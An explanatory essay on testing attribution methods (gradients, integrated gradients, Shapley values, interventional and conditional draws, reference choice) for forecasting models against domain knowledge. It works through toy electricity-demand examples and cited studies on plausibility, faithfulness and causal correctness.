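# Checking explanations of forecasting models against domain knowledge: plausibility, faithfulness and what the world does

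## What a forecast explanation says, and three ways it can be wrong

A forecasting model, or forecaster, predicts future values of a quantity from its past values and other inputs known at the time. Grid operators use forecasters to predict electricity demand, retailers to predict sales, and weather services to predict rain and wind. Many of the most accurate ones are neural networks or large collections of decision trees. Nobody can see from their parameters why a particular forecast came out high or low, so researchers have built methods to explain a forecast after it is made. These methods often produce an attribution, which is a set of scores meant to show how much each input contributed to the forecast.

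Domain experts then look at the scores. A load engineer expects cold weather to raise winter demand and public holidays to lower it, and an attribution that shows both will usually make the engineer trust the model more. This check is very common and takes little effort, but it conflates three questions: whether the explanation looks right, whether it accurately describes what the model does, and whether what the model does matches cause and effect in the world. An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

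### A demand forecaster

Next-day electricity demand is a good example because the inputs are few and familiar. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) explains hourly load forecasts for TransnetBW, which runs the transmission grid in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. The two forecasters, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, are foundation models, networks already trained on large collections of data that need no further training on the series being forecast. Each received past load, outside temperature, solar irradiance and an indicator set to 1 on Sundays and public holidays. Chronos-2 missed the true load by 156 MW on average, on a grid where load peaks at roughly 14 GW.

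Such networks are too big to write out, so take a toy forecaster with invented numbers. Let L be yesterday's demand in MW, T tomorrow's temperature in °C, H the holiday indicator, and c = max(0, 15 − T) the number of degrees by which tomorrow falls short of 15 °C. The forecast in MW is

$$f = 2000 + 0.7L + 40c - 900H + 20cH$$

Each degree of cold adds 40 MW on a working day and 60 MW on a holiday, when more people are at home with the heating on. Above 15 °C the temperature makes no difference. (Real demand climbs again in hot weather; the toy leaves that out.)

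Suppose tomorrow is a cold holiday, with L = 8,000, T = 5 and H = 1, and the toy model forecasts 7,300 MW. Most attribution methods explain a forecast by comparing it with the forecast for a reference input, a set of neutral values. Here the reference is a mild working day, with L = 7,500, T = 12 and H = 0, for which the model forecasts 7,370 MW. The forecast for the cold holiday is 70 MW lower, and an attribution method has to divide that −70 MW among the three inputs.

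### Four ways to score the inputs

The simplest score is the gradient, the derivative of the forecast with respect to one input:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient for temperature on the cold holiday is −60 MW per degree, so a day one degree warmer would get a forecast 60 MW lower. A gradient needs no reference input, but it only describes the effect of small changes from the day being explained. On a working day at 20 °C, the toy model's temperature gradient is zero, even though the same day at 12 °C would have had a higher forecast. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made this objection with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off. Once the function levels off, its gradient is zero, although the input raised the output to 1.

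Their remedy, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance covered:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the working day at 20 °C, the forecast falls by 40 MW per degree over the first three degrees of the path from 12 °C, then stays flat over the remaining five. Temperature therefore gets a score of −120 MW, which matches the fall in the forecast. The scores always add up to the forecast minus the reference forecast, a property called completeness.

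Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all orders in which inputs can be revealed. With n inputs, and f(S) for the forecast when only the inputs in the set S are known, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

In the toy example, revealing the cold before the holiday adds 280 MW (seven degrees at 40 MW each), and revealing it afterwards adds 420 MW (seven at 60). The average is 350 MW. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the common family of methods for estimating these values. It also gives a shortcut for linear models with independent inputs, where an input's score is its coefficient times its distance from its mean. If the mean of past demand is 7,500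 MW, the score for past demand is 0.7 × 500 = 350 MW.

f(S) is hard to compute because most forecasters cannot run with inputs missing. The missing values have to be replaced, and researchers disagree about what to replace them with when the missing input is correlated with the remaining ones. Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS accept incomplete inputs, so Hertel and colleagues could leave inputs out. They sorted the inputs into seven groups and ran all 128 combinations, which took about five seconds per forecast for Chronos-2 and six minutes for TabPFN-TS.

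The last method is to switch an input off and forecast again:

$$c_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = x_i')$$

Iyer (2026), in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, uses this for promotions, with scores in units sold, because merchants want to know how much would sell without the promotion. On the cold holiday, switching the holiday off raises the forecast from 7,300 to 8,000 MW, so the holiday's score is −700 MW.

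| Method, on the cold holiday | Past demand | Temperature | Holiday | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.7 MW per MW | −60 MW per °C | −700 MW per unit | does not apply |
| Integrated gradients | +350 MW | +350 MW | −770 MW | −70 MW |
| Shapley values | +350 MW | +350 MW | −770 MW | −70 MW |
| Switching off | +350 MW | +420 MW | −700 MW | +70 MW |

Every row is correct for the same forecaster. The switching-off scores don't add up to the total because cold and holiday interact, and both scores include that 140 MW interaction. Iyer reports the leftover as a separate term. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree in this toy example, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. As the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients credit the whole rise to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it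 equally. They concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a score means little until its user knows the reference and the rule for removing inputs.

### What a positive score means

Temperature scores +350 MW on the cold holiday, which means that tomorrow's 5 °C raises the forecast by 350 MW compared with a reference of 12 °C. The score is positive because the day is colder than the reference and the model forecasts lower demand at higher temperatures, so a positive score does not mean that warmth raises demand. The sign also depends on the reference. Against 0 °C, the same day scores −250 MW because it is warmer than the reference.

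The units of the scores need the same attention. An earlier study, *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025), plotted scores for TransnetBW's load in standardised form, where 1.0 stands for about 1,550 MW. A score of 0.2 is therefore 310 MW, twice the average error of Chronos-2 in the later study.

Past demand makes the scores even harder to interpret, because it already reflects the previous day's weather. In the 2026 study, when the temperature was below 15 °C, both forecasting models responded mainly to the change in temperature since the day before. A freezing day that follows another freezing day can therefore get a temperature score near zero. This will puzzle an engineer who expects cold to give a positive score, but it is consistent with how the models behave.

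Many papers also average the absolute scores over a test period and report each input's share of the total. These shares omit the sign of the scores and don't directly measure accuracy. For Chronos-2, past load accounted for 89% of the total, leaving 11% for holiday, temperature and irradiance together. Yet giving the model those three inputs cut its average error by 27%.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and causal correctness

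Plausibility is how right an explanation looks to people who know the field, and faithfulness is how accurately it reports the model's behaviour, sensible or not. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language models, argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that this was dangerous. Its example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing explanation that does not reflect the model may then be the worst case, because nothing about it prompts the judge to doubt it.

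Their main argument against using human approval as a test of faithfulness is that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. Having experts mark the "right" inputs in advance does not help either, because their marks describe what the model *should* have used, and a method must be able to explain wrong predictions too. Suppose a demand model misses the Christmas dip because it relies on last week's load. An engineer would grade a faithful attribution, which ranks last week's load highest, below an unfaithful one that credits the holiday.

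An explanation can also help its users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

The claim that people cannot judge faithfulness is a little too strong for forecasters. An engineer who knows that a model never received humidity can reject any explanation that credits humidity, but this relies on knowledge of the model rather than of electricity demand. Jacovi and Goldberg do not dismiss plausibility, but they want researchers to name which property they are measuring. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the model and will be inaccurate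 somewhere. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring that degree an open problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

Researchers working on time series still conflate plausibility with faithfulness. In *Towards Interpretable and Trustworthy Time Series Reasoning*, Pan, Ning and colleagues (2025) call for "faithful evaluation", but they include checks that a model's justifications match expert knowledge, which test plausibility. In the 2025 load study, Hertel and colleagues first tested their method on synthetic data with known answers. They had no such answers for the real load, so they used domain knowledge to judge the explanations.

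Causal correctness means that the effect an explanation states matches the effect that changing the input has in the world. None of the four methods measures this. Switching an input off tests only how the model responds. *Marginal Structural Models for Electricity Demand under Treatment-Confounder Feedback* (Jayanetti and Kalia, 2026) explains that a forecasting model describes demand under the conditions that occur, while a causal model describes how demand would change if an intervention changed those conditions.

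### Three ways to be wrong

**An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful.** Suppose a program explains every demand forecast with a temperature score taken from a textbook heating curve. Engineers would approve of the scores, which would be the same even if the forecaster ignored temperature. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats a warning from Adebayo and colleagues about a similar problem in image recognition: an edge detector's output can look like a coherent explanation of an image classifier while being unrelated to the classifier's decision. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared eight attribution methods on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the most plausible methods were not the most faithful. Attributions that are faithful on average may also be less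 reliable for a particular series. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) found its attributions faithful over 30 grocery series taken together, but single series departed substantially from the average.

**Faithful but implausible.** The model in *Interpretable modeling for short- and medium-term electricity load forecasting* (Hirose, 2020), built for Japanese load data, is designed so that yesterday's heat lowers today's forecast. An engineer who knows that hot weather raises summer demand might suspect a bug. In the model's simplest form, the forecast is yesterday's load, minus the effect of yesterday's weather, plus the effect of today's. If yesterday was exceptionally hot and today is cooler, yesterday's load includes air conditioning that nobody will run today, so the model subtracts it. A faithful explanation therefore has to show yesterday's temperature with the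 opposite sign to today's.

In other cases, an odd explanation may point to a real fault in the model. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to explain a weather model's poor rain forecast for Hurricane Laura, six hours after the storm reached land in August 2020. Moisture and wind, which drive rainfall, ranked low or did not appear, and the top inputs described the storm's surroundings. The researchers suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the model, working on a coarse grid, relies instead on correlations between rain and large-scale circulation. If they are right, the explanation revealed a fault that a more plausible one, with moisture ranked first, would have hidden.

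**Faithful and plausible, yet causally wrong.** Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference in Energy Demand Prediction*, fitted demand in the northern Great Plains of the United States to temperature, month by month. One version estimated the temperature effect first and dealt with the hour of day afterwards. Its coefficients *are* the model, so reading them off is about as faithful as an explanation can get, and more demand on hotter summer days is what any engineer expects. But hot hours tend to be midday hours, when people use more electricity anyway, and the regression credited part of that activity to the heat. Its coefficients differed by 47.8% from those of a regression that fitted hour and temperature together, and it overstated the effect of temperature in summer. (The joint regression is itself only as good as the authors' diagram of what causes what.)

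Humidity in the same data shows why this failure is hard to spot. Its raw correlation with demand was unexpectedly slightly negative, so the researchers looked for the cause and found that it was again the hour of day. The temperature effect had the right sign and raised no suspicion. Iyer found the same problem in retail, using generated sales data with known effects. When merchants scheduled promotions for weeks when sales would have been strong anyway, a neural forecaster overestimated the lift, or extra sales due to the promotion, by 33% to 40%. Its explanations had passed checks on stability, the direction of price effects and agreement with actual sales. The error can be smaller. In Ontario's daily demand, Jayanetti and Kalia found that adjusting for the previous day's confounding weather changed the temperature effect only from 9.34 to about 10 MW per squared degree.

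### The order of work

The steps of a sound check depend on one another, so their order matters.

1. Choose the question. Someone debugging a forecaster and someone trying to learn about electricity demand may need different references and different ways of removing inputs.
2. Write down what the field expects before looking at any scores. In the 2025 load study the holiday input *raised* forecasts on ordinary December weekdays. Hertel and colleagues called the pattern unexpected, then found a plausible reason for it in the long Christmas break. They may well be right, but an expert who explains patterns afterwards can rescue almost any of them.
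3. Test faithfulness against the model itself, leaving expert opinion out of it.
4. Compare the explanation with the written expectations. Without the faithfulness test, neither a match nor a mismatch says anything about the model.
5. Diagnose the disagreements. The fault may lie in the attribution method, the model or the data, and sometimes, as with yesterday's heat in Hirose's model, in the expectation.
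6. Test the stated effects against measured ones wherever somebody means to act on them, for instance by setting a price or planning a grid for a warmer climate.

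## Choosing whether the explanation should follow the model or the data

To compute f(S), the forecast when only the inputs in S are known, Shapley methods fill in the missing inputs in one of two main ways. When inputs are correlated, as they nearly always are in forecasting, the two ways can give very different scores for the same forecast.

The interventional way draws the missing values from past data and ignores the known ones:

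$$f_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the actual values of the known inputs and $X_{\bar S}$ for random draws of the others. The conditional way draws the missing values only from cases that match the known ones:

$$f_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Suppose a load forecaster takes the hour of day and the solar irradiance as inputs, and only the hour, 2 a.m., is known. The interventional method pairs 2 a.m. with irradiance from every hour on record, including noon in July. Some of these pairs, such as sunshine at 2 a.m., are off-manifold inputs, meaning combinations that do not occur in real data. The conditional method uses only irradiance measured at 2 a.m., which is zero.

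Interventional and conditional scores agree only if the inputs are independent, as Sarpong and Commey point out. Other authors call the interventional scores "marginal" and the conditional ones "observational", and the word "SHAP" covers both. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional draws, found them hard to compute, and substituted interventional ones on the assumption that inputs are independent. The confusion is worst for tree ensembles. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, list one version of TreeSHAP as interventional and another as an approximation to the conditional kind. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, found that the TreeSHAP they ran mostly tracked the interventional scores anyway. When a paper reports "SHAP values" for correlated inputs, readers need to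 know which kind it used.

### Two lags, one of them unused

Let x1 and x2 be two past values of a series, both standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The forecaster f = 10·x2 ignores x1. Today both values are 1 and the forecast is 10. If the two values are jointly normal, someone who knows only that x1 = 1 expects x2 to be 0.9 and the forecast to be 9.

| Known inputs | Interventional f(S) | Conditional f(S) |
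|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 0 | 9 |
| x2 only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Averaged over the two orders of revealing the inputs, the interventional scores are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(0-0)+(10-10)] = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(10-0)+(10-0)] = 10$$

and the conditional scores are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(9-0)+(10-10)] = 4.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(10-0)+(10-9)] = 5.5$$

Both pairs add up to 10. The model ignores x1, so 4.5 for x1 is wrong as a measure of what the model uses, but it is right as a measure of information, because x1 alone would let someone guess most of the forecast. An expert who expects both lags to matter will probably prefer the second pair and might take the first as a sign that something is broken.

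The difference is plainer on a less typical day, when x1 is −1 and x2 is still 1. The forecast is still 10 and the interventional scores are still 0 and 10, but the conditional scores become −4.5 and 14.5. The unused lag, x1, now appears to push the forecast down because an observer who saw only its low value would expect x2 to be low too.

### The causal argument for interventional draws

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the interventional approach is right in principle, not just a convenient approximation. They distinguish the real features of an object from the numbers fed into the algorithm. The temperature in Stuttgart has many causes and effects, but the only relevant effect of the temperature field in an input file is on the forecast. An engineer can overwrite that field without changing the load field next to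 it.

On this view, an input's contribution is what happens when somebody *sets* its field to a value and leaves the other fields alone. Causal inference writes this as do(X = x), to distinguish it from merely observing that X = x. Observing x1 = 1 raises the expected value of x2, whereas setting x1 to 1 does nothing to x2. For the fields of an input file, the effect of setting the inputs in S is

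$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where Y is the model's output. The right-hand side is the interventional f(S). Nobody needs to know what causes what in the world to compute it, since the only causal arrows involved run from the input fields to the output.

An interventional score for temperature describes only how the forecaster responds to a different temperature reading, and it may be a poor guide to how people in Stuttgart respond to different weather. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues prefer the name "marginal", partly because "interventional" can lead readers to confuse the two.

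Janzing and colleagues back the argument with numerical tests, which I would weigh less heavily if they stood alone.

The researchers computed interventional and conditional scores for linear models a thousand times and measured how far each fell from the "true" contribution, which they defined as an input's coefficient times its distance from its mean. The interventional scores came closer. But for a linear model that formula is the interventional score, so anyone who prefers the conditional definition would not accept it as the true contribution.

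The Dummy requirement, that an input that never changes the output should score zero, also supports following the model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The fitted model used only three of its ten inputs, but conditional Shapley values also gave nonzero scores to the other seven. An auditor using such scores to check that a model ignores a forbidden input could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

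### A loan and a leukaemia gene

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think neither interventional nor conditional scores are right in general. The choice depends on what the user wants to learn, because interventional scores are true to the model and conditional scores are true to the data. They give a case for each.

In the first, a bank turns down a loan applicant, who wants to know what to change. The researchers trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of score, then replaced up to ten of the top-ranked features, one at a time, with their average values. This is close to a deletion test. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

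For this model, the result was almost guaranteed. The log odds are linear in the inputs, so the interventional score of a feature equals the change that resetting it to its mean produces. The case is still a fair illustration, because the applicant is dealing with this particular model and gains nothing from changing a feature it ignores. (Whether the change would make the applicant any likelier to repay is another matter.)

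In the second case, from biology, the researchers took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and generated an artificial drug response by summing the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, and adding noise. They fitted a Lasso, a regression that tends to keep one input from a correlated group, possibly the wrong one, and drop the rest. Conditional scores spread credit across the group, including the inputs the Lasso dropped, and ranking genes by these scores recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by interventional scores.

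Replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated inputs, also helped interventional scores recover more true genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. A developer who wants credit spread across a forecaster's correlated lags can likewise change the model and keep the explanation method.

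Calling the conditional method "true to the data" slightly overstates what it does. Frye and colleagues show that when a model predicts as well as the data allow, each conditional score measures how informative an input is about the outcome. They checked this with survey data on drug use, training a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten inputs. The average gain in accuracy from adding an input agreed with its conditional score. But an informative input need not cause the outcome. A thermometer outside the control room could get a high conditional score in a load forecast, even though heating the thermometer itself would not change demand.

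An auditor sometimes wants to know which variables carry information about a model's output, even if the model doesn't use them directly. Chen and colleagues also fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional scores still credited body mass index, because it is correlated with inputs the model did use, such as waist circumference. If the omitted input were race, these scores could help an auditor detect that the model was using other inputs as a substitute for it.

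### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to interventional draws is that they run the model on impossible days, such as one with sunshine at 2 a.m. The load forecaster's training data included no such days, so its output for them may be nonsense, which then enters the scores. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* gives the example of an image classifier that happens to label pictures with many black pixels as dogs.

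 If an explanation method blacks out pixels to remove them, the scores for a real photograph of a dog partly reflect that quirk.

Frye and colleagues tested both kinds of score on generated data for which the correct explanation was known. Each data point had 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of points, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should give those five features the five largest scores. Interventional scores failed to do so in a quarter of cases when the noise was smallest and in two-thirds when it was largest. Conditional scores failed far less often. Interventional scores failed because they splice together values from different points, which breaks the correlations between features and so creates the same pattern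 that defines an outlier.

This experiment is better evidence than the linear ones because its standard of correctness does not come from either definition. But it uses a model built only to react to broken correlations, so the error rates probably overstate the problem for an ordinary load forecaster.

A third variant draws each missing input separately, which breaks even the correlations among the missing inputs and produces more impossible combinations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts rated this variant the clearest, so people may not notice the problem.

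### Three small models

Frye and colleagues also defend a stronger principle: two models that give the same output on all real data should get the same explanation. DAG-faithfulness, a criterion for explanations of time-series models, builds on this principle. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is here a diagram with an arrow from each past value that the forecast depends on directly. An explanation is DAG-faithful if its diagram implies the same conditional independences as the one the model has learned. To achieve this, a scoring method has to meet two conditions:

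- On-manifold evaluation: the scores depend only on what the model does on inputs that can occur.
- Conditional separation: an input scores zero if it adds no information about the forecast once all the other inputs are known.

We can compare the Shapley methods on three small models. The first is the forecaster from before, f1 = 10·x2. The second, f2 = 10·x2 − 18·x1, uses both lags. The third, f3 = 20·x2 − 10·x1, is for data in which x1 and x2 are always equal, like readings from two thermometers on the same mast, so it always gives the same forecast as f1. The table lists the explanations of each model's forecast for x1 = x2 = 1, with the mean, 0, as the reference.

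| Model and data | Interventional (x1, x2) | Integrated gradients (x1, x2) | Conditional (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1, correlation 0.9 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 4.5, 5.5 |
| f2, correlation 0.9 | −18, 10 | −18, 10 | −5.4, −2.6 |
| f1, lags always equal | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |
| f3, lags always equal | −10, 20 | −10, 20 | 5, 5 |

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator that Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses interventional draws, so with enough samples it would return the first column of scores.

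Interventional Shapley values fail on-manifold evaluation. In the last two rows, the two models give the same outputs on real data, yet x1 scores 0 for one and −10 for the other. Integrated gradients fail in the same way, which is more surprising because the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes only through inputs that can occur. They fail because the derivative measures the effect of changing x1 while x2 stays fixed, and x1 never changes without x2 in this example.

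Conditional Shapley values pass that test but fail conditional separation. For f1 with a correlation of 0.9, x2 alone determines the forecast, so x1 should score zero, but it scores 4.5. The second row shows that the sign of a score can also mislead. The model multiplies x2 by +10 and x2 is above average, yet x2 gets a conditional score of −2.6 because a high x2 makes a high x1 likely, and x1 lowers the forecast.

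Simpler conditional scores do even worse. One such score measures how far knowing x1 alone shifts the expected forecast, which is +9 for f1 and −9 for f2. Papers often average the absolute values of these scores over many days, and then a model that ignores x1 gets the same score as one that relies on it heavily.

One way to meet both conditions is to score each input as the forecast minus the forecast expected from all the *other* inputs. For f1 with a correlation of 0.9, the scores are 0 for x1 and 1 for x2, so they no longer add up to 10. When the lags are always equal, both scores are zero because each lag makes the other redundant. An explanation in which nothing contributes to a forecast of 10 is little use to an engineer, so conditional separation seems too strict for inputs that nearly duplicate each other.

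### Do models that agree on real data deserve the same explanation?

The best argument for the principle is that interventional scores can conceal unfair treatment. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on the sex input. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The interventional score for sex fell to zero in the second network, while the conditional scores stayed similar. If the first network treated women unfairly, the second did so almost as much, by reconstructing sex from other inputs, yet a regulator who saw only the interventional score would have cleared it.

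*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes a more deliberate version from earlier work by Slack and colleagues. A developer can take a model that relies entirely on race and change its behaviour only on impossible inputs, so that race gets an interventional score of zero.

But models that agree on past data can give different forecasts when conditions change. If the first of the two thermometers fails and reports the average value, 0, while the second correctly reads 1, f1 still forecasts 10 but f3 forecasts 20. Accuracy tests on past data could not have distinguished the models, and neither could the conditional scores of 5 and 5. The operator could have seen from the interventional scores of −10 and 20 that f3 depends on the difference between the two instruments.

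For any forecasting model in use, behaviour like f3's with a broken thermometer seems worth explaining, even if a defender of the principle could dismiss it as an accident of training. Sensors fail, and correlations between inputs shift as customers install heat pumps or solar panels, so an input that was once impossible can later occur. The principle holds for someone describing how a model behaved on a fixed dataset, but not for someone deciding whether to keep using the model.

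A user who cannot query the model has no choice between the two. A grid operator that buys forecasts from a vendor, for example, may have only the inputs and outputs. For such cases, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, trained a network on synthetic datasets to estimate Shapley values from the data and predictions alone. They note that models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values, so their method aims to be true to the data and could not distinguish f1 from f3.

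### Estimating conditional scores, and compromises

Conditional draws are also difficult in practice, because they need past cases that match the known inputs. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues gives the example of a person 5.879 feet tall, since few others in a dataset will have exactly that height. Load in megawatts has the same problem. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value of every input is unique, exact matching finds no match for today except today itself, and the first input in the order gets all the credit. Averaged over all orders, every input then gets the same score, whatever the model does.

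To fill in the missing values, analysts can accept near matches, assume a normal distribution, or train a second network. Each choice changes the scores, and analysts usually can't check the result except on synthetic data. An odd conditional score may therefore come from the estimator rather than the forecasting model.

Some models avoid the problem because they learned to work with missing inputs. When Hertel and colleagues withheld temperature from Chronos-2, it forecast load from the remaining inputs, including past load, which carries information about temperature. The resulting scores are therefore probably closer to conditional scores, although the two-lag example shows that such scores are not a reliable list of the inputs a model uses.

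Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise. Their method sets inputs as the interventional way does, but discards any combination that falls outside a chosen region Z of realistic inputs:

$$f_Z(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in Z\bigr]$$

This protects against the manipulation that Slack and colleagues demonstrated, but its scores depend on how tightly the user draws Z. If Z is a narrow band around x1 = x2, setting x1 to 1 leaves only values of x2 close to 1, and f1's unused lag again scores about 5. If Z is wide, the method gives the interventional scores again and evaluates the model on impossible inputs.

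An earlier compromise, from *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unlikely combinations count for less. Taufiq and colleagues showed that this can give a score of zero to the only input a model uses. If two inputs are independent standard normals and the model is exp(x1²/2), multiplying by the density cancels the model's dependence on x1.

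Even a perfect removal rule would leave some problems. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, report that Shapley values for single predictions cannot reliably detect the locally important inputs, even when the inputs are independent and the computation is exact.

### The reference input sets the question

The choice of reference input matters as much as the removal rule. Even a linear model has a different set of correct scores for each reference, and geoscientists long left this choice unstated. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed the effect of this choice using a small neural network. The network reads a map of one year's temperatures and estimates the global mean temperature due to outside influences such as greenhouse gases, so it has to ignore natural year-to-year variation. It learned from 70 climate simulations and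 had an average error of 0.068 °C on ten others.

For a simulated map of 2022, the network's estimate was 15.4 °C. The researchers explained this one number against four references.

| Reference map | Network's output for it | Difference to explain | Regions with most of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
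| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Most of the globe, led by the Himalayas, eastern Asia and North America |

The first row explains why the Earth is not at freezing point, and the second explains why 2022 was warmer than the late nineteenth century. A climate scientist who expected the second explanation but received the first might conclude that the network had learned nothing about global warming. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values for neural networks, gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a reference. If the researchers had given them different references, a reader could easily have mistaken the resulting disagreement for a difference between the methods.

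Zero is a common default baseline, but often a bad one. A globe at 0 °C everywhere is an off-manifold input. For a temperature in Fahrenheit, zero means about −18 °C, while for a standardised input it means the average of the training period. In an example from the 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues, a man's sex gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although both versions of the model make the same predictions. Averages can also be unrealistic. A Sunday-and-holiday indicator averages about one-sixth, but every real day is coded 0 or 1.

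A set of real days is often a better reference. Interventional Shapley values average the scores against each reference in the set, so an engineer can ask why this Sunday's forecast is high compared with other January Sundays. Using similar days also produces fewer impossible combinations of input values, because the values being combined come from similar conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest matching the reference to the case on everything the user cannot change. For a shop manager, the reference would be the same shop in the same week without the promotion.

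### Debugging, scientific study and planning

Interventional scores are the better choice for debugging. The engineer wants to know which input field produced a strange forecast, and a method that assigns importance to fields the model doesn't use leads them to check the wrong ones. A sensible reference is a similar day that the model forecast well. If the scores change a lot when the engineer swaps one set of similar days for another, the model may be reacting to inputs that mix values from different days, and those inputs are worth checking separately.

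Conditional scores, or a model that shares weight among correlated inputs, are more useful to a scientist who wants to know which past values carry information about the outcome. Scoring the correlated inputs as a group is often simplest. In the two-lag example, both methods give the lags a combined score of 10, so they no longer disagree, but the group score doesn't show which lag matters.

Chen and colleagues suggested in 2020 that rewriting a model in terms of independent inputs could remove the conflict. But the two-lag model can be rewritten with independent inputs in more than one way, and two versions that make the same forecasts can divide the credit differently. If the inputs are x2 and the part of x1 that x2 does not predict, x2 gets all 10 units of credit. If they are x1 and the part of x2 that x1 does not predict, x1 gets 9 units and the remainder of x2 gets 1. A scientist still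 has to use knowledge from outside the model to decide which lag to keep whole.

Planning is harder because a planner changes the world, and several inputs then change together. Suppose a grid planner wants to know how a hotter summer would affect demand. An interventional score for temperature holds yesterday's load fixed, though yesterday would have been hotter too. A conditional score lets the other inputs change with temperature, but it does so according to past correlations, which include changes that heat does not cause. Some versions of the Shapley value use a causal diagram to determine which inputs should change, but according to the 2022 survey, such diagrams are unknown in the vast majority of applications.

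The planner can instead build the whole scenario, setting every affected input to a consistent value, and run the forecaster on it. For the small models, raising both lags by one unit raises the forecast by 10 under f1 and lowers it by 8 under f2. This avoids dividing the change among the inputs, but it still shows only how the model responds.

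## Writing domain knowledge down as tests before looking

A planner can write down how the forecast should change if tomorrow's temperature changes, then change the temperature, run the forecaster again and compare the two forecasts. This tests the model's behaviour directly, without an attribution method. The planner doesn't have to choose a reference input or divide credit among inputs, and SHAP or integrated gradients can't be the cause of a failure.

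### Statements that can fail

"Temperature should matter" is too vague to be a useful test, because any nonzero effect satisfies it. For the toy demand forecaster, a load engineer could write that on a working day between 0 and 12 °C, lowering tomorrow's temperature by 3 °C should raise the forecast by 60 to 200 MW if the other inputs stay the same. The forecaster passes this test, with a rise of 120 MW.

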